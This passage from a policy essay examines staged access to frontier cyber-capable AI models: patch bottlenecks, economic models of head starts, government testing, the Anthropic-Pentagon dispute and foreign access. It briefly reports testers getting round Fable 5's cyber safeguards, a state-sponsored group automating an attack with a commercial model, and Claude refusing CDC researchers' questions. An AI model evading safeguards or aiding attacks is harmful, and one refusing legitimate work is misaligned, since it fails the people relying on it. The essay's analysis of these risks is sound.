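Mythos Preview probably doesn't explain the whole increase either. Flaws credited to the members' own security teams rose from about 4 to 32 per member per month, as you'd expect if the model was finding them. But reports from outside researchers, who didn't have the model, roughly tripled. Mosk attributes only about a third of the rise to the internal teams, or two fifths on a looser count.

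Finding more flaws is only useful if it leads to fewer successful attacks. Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of the members' newly published flaws within a month. After the launch, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws didn't noticeably change. The share fell because members were publishing many more flaws that attackers weren't using.

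Mosk found no sign that publishing the extra flaws helped attackers, which was a real danger, but also found no clear drop in attacks. The data rule out a doubling of attacks, but exploited flaws are too rare for the data to rule out a moderate rise or fall. A drop might also take longer to appear, since attackers had largely prepared the secret attacks of mid-2026 before the launch.

### Why repair became the bottleneck

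After Mythos Preview reports a flaw, people do most of the remaining work. They have to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write to the maintainers, who then design a patch. Designing a patch takes two weeks on average for the serious flaws the model finds. Some maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and a few asked it to report flaws more slowly. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) likewise describes how, when possible flaws become easy to find, the bottleneck becomes checking them, reviewing patches and getting fixes into new releases.

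How quickly flaws get patched also depends on who owns the code. Companies using a public Claude model through Anthropic's scanner patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were fixing their own code, so they didn't have to wait for a volunteer to do it.

Mosk found that software makers took no longer than before to fix flaws reported by outsiders, which seems to contradict this. But the records behind this finding cover only flaws that companies eventually fixed and published. The 13 members together published about 470 extra flaws a month, whereas Glasswing as a whole had found more than 10,000 by late May. The larger figure covers more organisations, but a queue of unpublished flaws could easily have built up.

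A patch also doesn't protect anyone who hasn't installed it. The software industry takes about 63 days on average to deal with a known flaw, according to the figure Landolt and colleagues use. If a partner found a flaw on 7 April, the day of the launch, and the patch took two weeks, another 63 days for installation would run to 23 June, two weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June.

Fable 5's block on exploit writing preserved part of the head start after that date. Without it, the head start would have lasted only about two months from the launch, and many flaws would still have been unfixed by then even if partners had found them all on the first day. Publishing a patch is also dangerous, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. BIS's *When machines attack*, a paper on cyber threats to the financial sector, warns that AI is shrinking the time firms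 have to repair flaws and that unpatched software is becoming the main way attackers get into many systems.

A lab could lengthen the head start, but that does little if the repair teams are already at full capacity. Paying for more repair work might do more. Anthropic donated $4 million, far less than the $100 million it set aside in credits for running the model, although the credits can also help with repairs because the model can write patches. A lab could also end the head start once a set share of important systems has the fixes, instead of on a fixed date.

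### OpenAI's wider programme

OpenAI began with broader eligibility. Its Trusted Access for Cyber, which started in February 2026, accepts companies as well as individual security workers who prove their identity. OpenAI limits its strongest tools to a smaller group, and in November only selected customers in the Daybreak Red tier got GPT-6 Cyber. ESRB (2026), the European Union's watchdog for risks to the financial system, also contrasted highly restricted access with tiers that let more people in.

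Tiered access suits a profession in which much of the work happens outside large companies, because a lab can give an independent researcher a moderately capable tool without trusting her with everything. But the lab must judge thousands of people, and a passport check confirms only their identity. Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's approach by adopting three tiers.

Both companies also vet life scientists, but for a different reason. Software makers can use early access to fix flaws before attackers exploit them. A drug company can't remove the body's vulnerabilities in the same way, so the case for giving it early access to a biology model rests on the medicines it might develop. Public health laboratories are closer to defenders because they could work on vaccines and tests, but these can take far longer to develop than a software patch.

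### When a head start is worth the delay

A head start also has a drawback, because everyone else must wait. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models this trade-off with a bank and an attacker who both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs what it finds, while the attacker needs only one flaw to break in. A policymaker chooses how long the bank has the AI tool to itself and how much of the harm from a breach the bank must pay for. The bank then decides how hard to work on defence, and the attacker decides how quickly to search.

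A simplified example with invented numbers shows the trade-off in choosing how long a head start to give a bank. If a tool goes to everyone today, the expected harm from a breach is $50 million. Each month of head start lets the bank halve the remaining expected harm but costs other users $5 million in lost benefits. The total cost is $30 million after one month ($25 million in expected harm and $5 million in delay), $22.5 million after two, $21.25 million after three and about $23 million after four, so a three-month head start is best.

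If each month of delay cost other users $30 million instead, even a one-month delay would raise the total to $55 million, so immediate release would be better. If the bank could hardly reduce the danger, a head start would achieve little, and the lab should release the tool if its benefits exceeded the $50 million and otherwise withhold it.

Now suppose customers bear most of the cost of a breach, so the bank works less hard and removes only 8% of the danger each month. The first month of the head start then saves $4 million and costs $5 million, so the head start is no longer worth having. Gans considers liability and timing together because liability affects whether the bank uses the time a head start gives it.

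The example leaves out the attacker's response. An attacker who expects the bank to repair its flaws soon has a reason to hurry, and the bank's extra spending on defence can then exceed the harm it prevents. Gans therefore finds that making the bank pay for only part of the harm can be better than full liability. A longer head start favours higher liability, because the bank does more of its work while the attacker is shut out. In the main case Gans considers, a long enough head start makes full liability the best policy. The more valuable wide availability is, the stronger the case for a shorter head start and weaker liability.

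Gans also finds that when both sides have better search tools, staged access is the right choice in more situations, but the best head start isn't necessarily longer. These results hold when the bank starts with few flaws for an attacker to find, so they may not apply to a hospital running twenty-year-old software.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) also models a race to find a flaw. The defender finds flaws at rate *m* and repairs them at rate *μ*, while *θ* is a number that rises with the value of a successful attack and falls with its cost. The attacker gives up once *mμ* reaches *θ*. Until then, the chance that the attacker finds the flaw first is 1 − √(*mμ*/*θ*).

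With *θ* at 4 and *μ* at 1, raising *m* from 0.25 to 1 makes the attacker work about a third harder, but his chance of winning falls from 75% to 50%. An increase in attempted attacks during a head start therefore doesn't prove that the head start is failing. The attacker stops at *m* = 4, or at *m* = 2 if the repair rate doubles, so faster repair can substitute for better discovery.

### The Mythos case in one model

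Landolt and colleagues applied their model to the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. It gives an attacker and a defender one attempt each per week at the next stage of their work. An attacker using Mythos Preview has a 31% chance each week of finding a given flaw, then a 26% chance each week of turning it into a working attack, so the two stages take about seven weeks on average. A defender using Mythos Preview needs about ten weeks to find the flaw and write, test and publish a patch, so the attacker usually finishes first if everyone gets access at the same time.

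An attacker who has only Opus 4.6 needs nearly twelve weeks, which puts a defender with Mythos Preview slightly ahead. Keeping Mythos Preview from both sides wouldn't help the defender, who would need about thirteen weeks with Opus 4.6. So in this model of attack and defence, the difference between the two sides' tools matters more than how good the tools are.

In the full version, with two flaws and patches installed gradually, the best head start was 24 weeks. It cut attacks from 0.34 per week under immediate release to 0.27. With a single flaw, 12 weeks was enough.

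The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The weekly chances are estimates from five simulated experts, all run on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The model also assumes that attackers never get the new AI system early or find an equally good one elsewhere. Landolt and colleagues picked a cost of delay from the range in which the best head start is neither zero nor the maximum. A head start remained the best choice in 95% of their simulations for this release, so the case for having one is fairly robust within the model, but the figure of 24 weeks is much less so.

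### Do labs become kingmakers?

Anthropic's choice of partners affects competition between them and everyone else. Two partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and their rivals had to work with weaker tools in April. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were also partners, and they sell access to the model through their cloud services. City AM's *Why Mythos could destroy Britain’s banking industry* highlights JPMorganChase's place among the launch partners, which other banks may have envied.

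The best defence of these choices is that the launch partners' software is so widely used. A repair to Windows or to Cisco's network equipment protects many people outside Glasswing. Attackers also target this software more than most. By Mosk's count, they have exploited 2.4% of the flaws that the launch partners and IBM published between January 2024 and March 2026, compared with about 1.5% for other firms.

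But of the 1,624 flaws from that period that attackers had exploited by October 2026, only 221 (14%) were in those 13 members' products. This is a count of flaws, not a measure of damage, and one flaw in Windows could do more damage than fifty in obscure website plugins. Still, the figure supports Anthropic's decision to expand the programme beyond the technology giants.

Marginal Revolution's *Mythos assorted links* (2026) asks whether the economy will become more concentrated because only larger institutions can afford good patches. That is plausible but unsettled. Mosk's study shows that members gained an advantage in finding flaws, but it doesn't measure sales or market share. A two-month advantage might not matter much where customers sign contracts for years, though one that returns with each new model probably would.

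Anthropic could answer part of the complaint by publishing more about how it selects partners. It may have good reasons not to name them all, since a list of organisations with a powerful hacking tool could attract thieves. Those reasons don't apply to its scoring method, the number of applicants it rejected or its grounds for rejecting them. It would also help if Anthropic disclosed which choices were its own, because US officials now take part in them. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that the question of who may use these models is quietly moving out of open politics.

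### Those outside the programme

Small organisations could lose out in two ways, by not getting the tool or by not having the staff to use it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, provides a way to compare them. A head start protects an organisation only if it finishes its repairs before attackers get an equivalent tool and before the public release. If all the waiting times are random with constant rates, the chance of this is

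*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − *e*<sup>−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*</sup>)

where *μ* is now the rate at which the organisation finishes its work, *λ* is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and *τ* is the length of the head start in years.

Commey's illustrative value for *λ* is 0.95, which means attackers take a little over a year on average. With a three-month head start, a company that usually needs a month to finish has an 89% chance of doing so in time. A hospital that needs six months has a 35% chance with the same tool. A one-year head start would raise the hospital's chance to 64%. More staff could help the hospital as much as more time.

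Most hospitals buy their software, so they depend on the supplier to fix it. Admitting the supplier to the programme may protect hundreds of hospitals, provided they install the patches. Similarly, Anthropic has scanned many open-source projects itself, so their maintainers can benefit without joining. But the scans give maintainers more reports to deal with, and some already had too many.

Independent researchers, who earn money by finding flaws in other companies' products, didn't get the model in April either. Mosk estimates that after the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing members' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than before, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code. Part of the drop may continue an earlier decline. If the estimates are right, some of the benefit spread to software outside the programme because skilled researchers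 moved on to it. Mosk doesn't measure what happened to the researchers' income.

Exclusion does more harm if capable attackers can get around it. Commey's model assumes, for illustration, that these attackers find a substitute in about a year on average, while ordinary defenders take about 17 months. Restricting an AI model would then delay the defenders more than the attackers it was meant to stop. Restriction could still be right, because amateur criminals have few other ways to get such a tool and would gain the most from a public release.

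The evidence on whether other models can substitute for Mythos Preview is mixed. R Street's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new* reports a test by Aisle, a security startup, in which all eight cheap, openly available models detected one of the best-known flaws Mythos Preview had found. But Aisle had given them the relevant code, and knowing where to look is a large part of finding a flaw. Aisle also sells repair services and may gain from showing that expensive models aren't necessary. On ExploitBench, which tests how well models write attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. An attacker without Mythos Preview could therefore find some of the same flaws, but would be worse at exploiting them.

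### The risk of leaks

Admitting more organisations makes exclusion less unfair but gives thieves more targets. Suppose, for illustration, that each partner has a 0.5% chance per year of letting an outsider use its access. The chance that at least one partner does so in a year is then about 22% with 50 partners and about 63% with 200.

A stolen login is less serious than stolen weights, because the lab still runs the model and can cut off the account once it notices. A stolen list of unpatched flaws may be worse. In May, Anthropic knew of 827 confirmed serious flaws in open-source software that it hadn't yet reported to maintainers, and its partners had many more of their own. A thief with that list wouldn't need the model to find the flaws, and the lab couldn't take the information back.

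## Should governments get access before the public?

A government may want access to an unreleased model to test how dangerous it is, or to use it for its own work, including defence and intelligence. The arguments for testing access differ from those for operational access.

Testing needs to happen before a lab releases a model, because afterwards people can misuse whatever the testers missed, and nobody can take back published weights. A small team can do the tests in weeks, and the public benefits if the lab fixes what they find. By contrast, an intelligence analyst who gets the model on the same day as the public can still do the same work with it, and loses only an advantage over other people. That advantage may matter a great deal against a hostile army, but it is harder to justify against the state's own citizens.

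### What government testers do

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. AISI is part of the British government, but it has no statutory power to demand a model or stop a release, so it depends on the labs' consent.

What testers can learn depends on the access the lab gives them. They need a version without safeguards to find out what the model can do, and the version planned for release to find out whether the safeguards hold. Hurel and colleagues also distinguish black-box access, where testers can only send requests and read the replies, from white-box access, where they can examine the weights and training data.

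In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work under voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, after renegotiating its earlier partnerships. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Labs often give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings.

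AISI published its results for Mythos Preview, but CAISI's work is harder to follow. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) cites news reports that the administration had asked CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. The public learned from Anthropic, which developed Fable 5, that CAISI had tested the model and viewed its safeguards favourably.

Government testing has mostly led labs to repair safeguards. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and had shown that an attacker could exploit them about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. More than a dozen reports from AISI on weaknesses in OpenAI's biological safeguards also led to fixes.

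Testing had less effect before the launch of Fable 5. Anthropic released the model even though AISI's testers had got round some of its cyber safeguards. Anthropic said it had also worked with the US government on safety before the launch, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Officials still cut off access in June, so the company's cooperation hadn't secured lasting clearance.

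The case for testing access is strong even so. A lab that wants to sell a model shouldn't be the only judge of its dangers, and officials may know things about attackers that the lab doesn't. In Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, says that labs lack the experience to judge which threats are realistic, while security officials often lack the technical depth to tell new threats from familiar ones. He also warns that a model can look unremarkable on its own and become a potent hacking tool once someone connects it to other software.

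Testing also creates a security risk because, as the Congressional Research Service points out, federal systems holding sensitive details about many models could attract attackers. That is a reason to limit who holds the test versions and for how long, but not to skip the tests.

### What Memorandum 11 asks for

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026 directs the military, the intelligence agencies and other security bodies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". It gave them 120 days, until 3 October, to change their buying procedures so they could quickly adopt models from several companies.

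Trump's stated aim was to close the gap between what the public can use and what national security staff can use, which suggests he thought officials were behind the public. The memorandum doesn't require a lab to serve the government first or to withhold a model from anyone else. It supports giving officials prompt access, but giving them access before the public would need a further argument.

The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, as far as the law permits. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year.

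Trump also barred the agencies from using AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads remain responsible for how their staff use it. But he revoked the Biden administration's memorandum on the subject and the related guidance, which had prohibited some uses, such as removing humans from critical steps in a decision to use nuclear weapons. Part of the new policy is in a classified annex.

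### The case for state use

If a hostile state can use a strong model to find flaws in American power stations, the people protecting those stations need a model at least as good. A government agency repairing its own networks is in much the same position as a bank in Glasswing, so the argument for giving defenders a head start also applies to the agency.

The military also wants to act faster than its enemies. Ferren and Nguyen report that officials credited Maven, a Palantir system that incorporates Claude, with cutting the targeting process in Iran from days to minutes. That speed could be decisive in a war, though the figure doesn't measure how accurate the targeting was.

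Accountability is another argument for the state. The state has a duty to protect everyone in its territory. Voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a programme, but the public can't vote out the head of Anthropic. If someone has to decide how to use a dangerous ability in a war, elected leaders and the officers who answer to them have a much better claim than a company does.

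This argument depends on voters and Congress being able to find out what officials did. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, welcome the memo's emphasis on commanders' responsibility, but Horowitz questions whether anyone trusts this White House to carry it out.

### The case against

AI could greatly reduce the labour that surveillance requires. Suppose an agency has lawfully bought the location records of a million people, and an analyst needs an hour to work out one person's habits and contacts. Analysing everyone would take about 500 years of full-time work, so the agency has to choose whom to investigate. A thousand copies of a model, each taking a minute per person, could finish in under 17 hours. People would then lose the protection that limited analyst time had given them, even if the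 law stayed the same.

A ban on unlawful surveillance also depends on who interprets the law. For years the NSA collected Americans' phone records in bulk under a reading of the Patriot Act that a secret court had approved. Edward Snowden revealed the programme to the public in 2013, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the statute didn't authorise it. Throughout those years, officials could have truthfully said that they believed the programme was lawful.

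In war, a model's mistake can kill people. The Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, says its 2023 rule requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The rule doesn't necessarily require a person to approve each strike. Memorandum 11 gave the department 90 days to revise it. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the rule to particular weapons.

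Intelligence agencies also have a reason to leave software flaws unrepaired, because they can use them to spy. The NSA kept a Windows flaw secret for years and told Microsoft only after losing control of the attack code it had built. Other hackers used that code in the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which disrupted British hospitals. Giving such an agency a better tool for finding flaws makes the public safer only if the agency reports enough of what it finds.

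Ordinary people can't inspect or match these abilities. A defence lawyer can hire an expert to challenge a fingerprint match, but she can't test a classified model. While labs keep exploit writing from the public, a journalist also can't use the best models to check how the state might get into her phone. (The more extreme danger, that a small group could use exclusive access to seize power, belongs to "May a lab use capabilities that it keeps from the public?")

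### Anthropic's two conditions

Anthropic tried to meet two of these objections through its contracts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

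Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing surveillance law wasn't written for what AI makes possible. He accepted that the Pentagon, not a company, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

The Pentagon held that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, it said it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, so the dispute was largely about who decides. Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He thinks that a company is free to criticise the government or decline its business, but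 that the military can't build its plans around a vital supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide its services without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused. Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

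Two courts applied different statutes and reached different results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic. She found that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticising them and had no real evidence that it would sabotage its models. The statute they used covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, and she held that Anthropic didn't fit the definition of an adversary.

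The appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation two to one on 25 September. The majority held that the statute, which covers manipulation by "any person", doesn't require bad intent, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The majority also found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements.

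Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the Pentagon's fear that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The court's majority thought this fear reasonable, partly because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. That evidence is fairly weak, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked with officials to resolve the problem. But a model's training can cause refusals that nobody planned, and a commander has good reason to worry about that.

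Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former security officials support the request, arguing that no company can keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could bring a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

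### May a lab attach conditions?

Neither ruling requires a lab to sell without conditions or requires the Pentagon to accept a lab's conditions. A lab also seems morally entitled to set limits if it states them before the sale. A lab that declines to help with something isn't deciding whether the state may do it. Hegseth himself told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, which weakens the claim that the company's terms gave it a veto over the military.

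The answer would change if only one lab had an ability the country urgently needed, because the lab could then determine what the military did by refusing to provide it. Congress would then have a strong reason to set the terms itself. A lab also shouldn't switch off or secretly alter a system that soldiers are relying on, and Memorandum 11's rule against this is reasonable. It is less clear whether the rule also covers a written limit on use, which forbids something without giving the company the power to prevent it.

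The Pentagon can refuse to buy a model if it dislikes the terms, and can reasonably keep that model out of the weapons it orders. But barring contractors from all business with the model's developer goes much further than is needed to protect those weapons. It would also deter other labs from setting conditions, including ones that make their products safer.

Anthropic's conditions gave the public less protection than the dispute might suggest. The company had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it might never have known if an agency had broken them.

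### Which safeguards exist?

Protection that doesn't rely on a company's contract would have to come from rules on the agencies. One such rule would separate the agencies that test models from those that use them. An agency that does both has a reason to call a model too dangerous for the public while keeping it for its own work. This separation is only partial now. AISI and CAISI are outside the military and the intelligence services, but other agencies' staff can join CAISI's tests. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, determines which models the order covers. NIST's announcement of the May agreements mentions no rule limiting test versions to testing, and such a rule would be an obvious improvement.

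Time limits exist for testing but not for use. The same executive order gives testers up to 30 days. Trump had pulled an earlier draft with a 90-day window over concerns about competition with China, according to Ferren and Nguyen. Memorandum 11 doesn't limit how long agencies may use a model that the public can't. A fixed limit on use would work for abilities that the lab plans to release anyway. For exploit writing, which may never reach the public, Congress could instead make agencies justify continued use every six months.

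Congress also receives only partial reports. By law, the executive must keep Congress's intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities, but the committees do much of this work in private. When an agency head grants an exception under Memorandum 11, the memorandum requires a report only to two White House advisers. Hickok notes that the executive order doesn't require an unclassified report to Congress or give any role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Trump has also told federal contractors to involve the White House when Congress asks them for information, according to a news item published alongside Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*. That could make it harder for members of Congress to learn from a lab what an agency is doing with the lab's model.

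Reports can reveal abuse but can't define it. Nguyen wants Congress to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into statute so that the executive doesn't decide alone what is banned. To answer Amodei's objection, the statute would also have to cover searches that are lawful today but that AI makes possible on a much larger scale.

Unclassified summaries are the easiest of these safeguards to add, because US intelligence agencies already publish yearly figures on some kinds of surveillance, including certain searches for Americans' communications. The agencies could add how many people's records a model analysed and how many serious errors the agencies found. CAISI could publish which models it tested, for how long, and whether the lab fixed the problems, without revealing the attacks it used.

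## Which public counts when access stops at a border?

Congress and the American courts can check how US agencies use a model, but they answer to Americans, and about 96% of people live outside the United States. Many of them wrote text and code that labs trained on, and many depend on software that the models can attack. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using Anthropic's two newest models.

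### Customers, citizens or everyone affected

"The public" could mean a lab's customers, the citizens of its home country, or everyone its models affect. The right meaning depends partly on the duty. A contractual duty covers customers anywhere, so a Danish firm that has paid for Claude has the same kind of claim to service or a refund as a Texan firm. The duty not to impose unfair risks covers anyone who bears the risk, including people who aren't customers.

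OpenAI and Anthropic both say they work for the benefit of humanity, which gives them no reason to put Americans first. The usual reason for a lab to do so is that its government wants it to.

### The case for putting citizens first

A government taxes its citizens and answers to them at elections, so they can reasonably expect it to protect them first. In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988), the philosopher Robert Goodin defended this priority without assuming that foreigners matter less. He argued that everyone has a general duty to protect everyone else, but that people fulfil it better when each state looks after its own population, much as a hospital assigns each patient to a doctor. On this view, US officials may protect American power stations first because that is their share of the general duty.

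The other main argument for stopping access at the border is security. American police can investigate a customer in Ohio more easily than one abroad, and a hostile intelligence service can hide behind a front company in a friendly country. The danger is real. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025.

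This supports keeping a hacking tool from hostile states and checking foreign customers carefully, but it is a poor reason to exclude every foreigner. The June ban covered a Canadian engineer at Anthropic who had helped build Mythos 5, although the company knew far more about her than about most of its American customers.

Priority for citizens can also have a limit. In *On the Ethics of Vaccine Nationalism* (2021), Ezekiel Emanuel, Allen Buchanan and colleagues argued that a government could keep Covid-19 vaccines for its own residents until deaths fell below a crisis level, and should then share them. Similarly, the US government might keep a new hacking tool at home until urgent repairs to its most important systems were finished.

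But the case for waiting is weaker with a model than with a vaccine. Nobody can reuse a dose, whereas a lab can serve a hospital in Boston and one in Berlin from the same weights. The two hospitals compete only for computing time and possibly the staff who vet them.

### The case for counting everyone

Goodin's argument also gives foreigners a claim. If a state's duty to its citizens is its share of a duty to everyone, then people whose own state can't protect them may turn to other states. Goodin had refugees in mind, but the argument could also apply to frontier models, because few countries have a company that can build one, and the rest have no domestic company they could make responsible for providing access.

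The arguments from contribution and risk also apply to people in other countries. A Brazilian programmer whose code helped train a model has as good a claim to a share of the gains as an American one. An attacker who uses a model against a widely used program can harm its users in any country, much as the hackers behind WannaCry did.

### How the EU's cyber agency got access

European officials began asking for access to Mythos in April 2026. By early May, euro area finance ministers had taken up the matter because European banks lacked access. Later that month, Commission officials flew to San Francisco to negotiate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already expressed interest in offering the model to governments allied with the United States, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*. He also warned against using it for undemocratic purposes or against a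 country's own citizens.

Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Claude Mythos at the end of May. Clubic's *Claude Mythos arrive à l'ENISA, mais l'Europe veut garder ses données* describes two obstacles. Anthropic wanted approval from the US administration before giving the model to a foreign government, and the administration had already rejected several attempts to widen access. The two sides also disagreed about how much Anthropic would learn about European systems while ENISA used the model to examine them.

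The second obstacle would remain even with a friendly government in Washington. An agency that sends its code to an American company's computers may reveal where its defences are weak, so a European government could reasonably decline a free scan.

The June directive came before the parties had settled. It named Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and some organisations kept access to the older Mythos Preview. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) named two of them, the American companies Dragos and Cisco, and reported that ENISA was cut off. When officials let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 two weeks later, American organisations got it first.

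ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after the offer. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA didn't get. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) cites one unnamed person who said the UK's AI Security Institute didn't get it either, although the institute had been among the first foreign bodies to test the original model.

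American agencies may now be further ahead. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced on 30 November that verified public-sector security teams could use Mythos 5.2 through a part of Amazon's cloud set up for US government work. A service of that kind naturally starts with American customers, so the announcement doesn't prove there is a rule that Americans go first. But there is no published rule for when foreign agencies will get access.

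### What allies received

When Anthropic added organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing on 2 June, Techzine relayed a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA had also been granted access. ENISA's spokesperson said the conditions were still under discussion, so the report was premature about ENISA, and its claim about NATO needs some caution too.

A month later, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Washington's changes of policy had frustrated European allies, who were still demanding access while building their own defence AI. The July summit's official agenda barely mentioned access.

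NATO's access to OpenAI's models is better documented. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, published on 17 November, says that NATO's communications agency has advanced cybersecurity models and has used up to 300 billion tokens a month. That is heavy use, but it doesn't show whether NATO's networks are safer. The Straits Times' *Defence alliance NATO partners with OpenAI on cybersecurity* adds that OpenAI has partnerships with ENISA and the national agencies of France, Germany and Poland, and that Ukraine uses its tools to protect civilian infrastructure.

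Even the closest intelligence partners of the United States had no guarantee of access. The ban in June covered Australian security agencies and Australians working on AI in the United States. HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* reports that Trahan, one of the two main sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, wants priority access for the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. David Wroe of Good Ancestors, an Australian organisation, welcomed the idea but said he understood why the Americans were careful about who got such powerful tools.

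Giving allies priority would help Australia but not Kenya. It would extend access from one country to five, chosen more for their old intelligence ties than for their need or their skill at repairing software.

### Countries with no partner at all

Anthropic hasn't published the list of countries in the June expansion. Even if it covered 25 countries, about 170 of the United Nations' 193 members would have had no organisation in it. Those countries may still benefit, because a hospital in Nairobi gets the same Windows patch as one in New York. But nobody in the programme may be looking at tax software that only one of those governments uses.

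Anthropic's way of choosing partners could make this worse. Anthropic estimates that, for most partners, an attack could affect 100 million people. An attack that cut off electricity to an entire country of three million would fall far short of that. A test based on the share of a population at risk would give small countries a better chance of access, and a regional agency could use the model on behalf of several of them.

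RUSI expects developing countries to look elsewhere if American models become too hard to rely on, and some have already begun. It lists models built for particular regions, including Latam-GPT in Latin America, SEA-LION in Southeast Asia and UlizaLlama in Africa. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, while Huawei markets DeepSeek to African and Latin American customers. Latam-GPT, at least, wasn't a reaction to the June order, since Chile's president announced it in February.

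### Building at home

Richer countries have more options, and the June shutdown made those options more attractive. British companies including BAE Systems and Babcock plan to help design what they call the country's first fully sovereign frontier model. The French bank BNP Paribas is working with the French developer Mistral AI on its own cybersecurity model.

The Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse* reports that, under a plan announced in July, the European Commission and ENISA will write a "European blueprint" with conditions for access to advanced cyber models. The EU will also build its own capacity to evaluate such models, due to operate in 2027. Meanwhile, the Commission advises organisations to start finding and fixing flaws with the models they can already get, including open-source ones.

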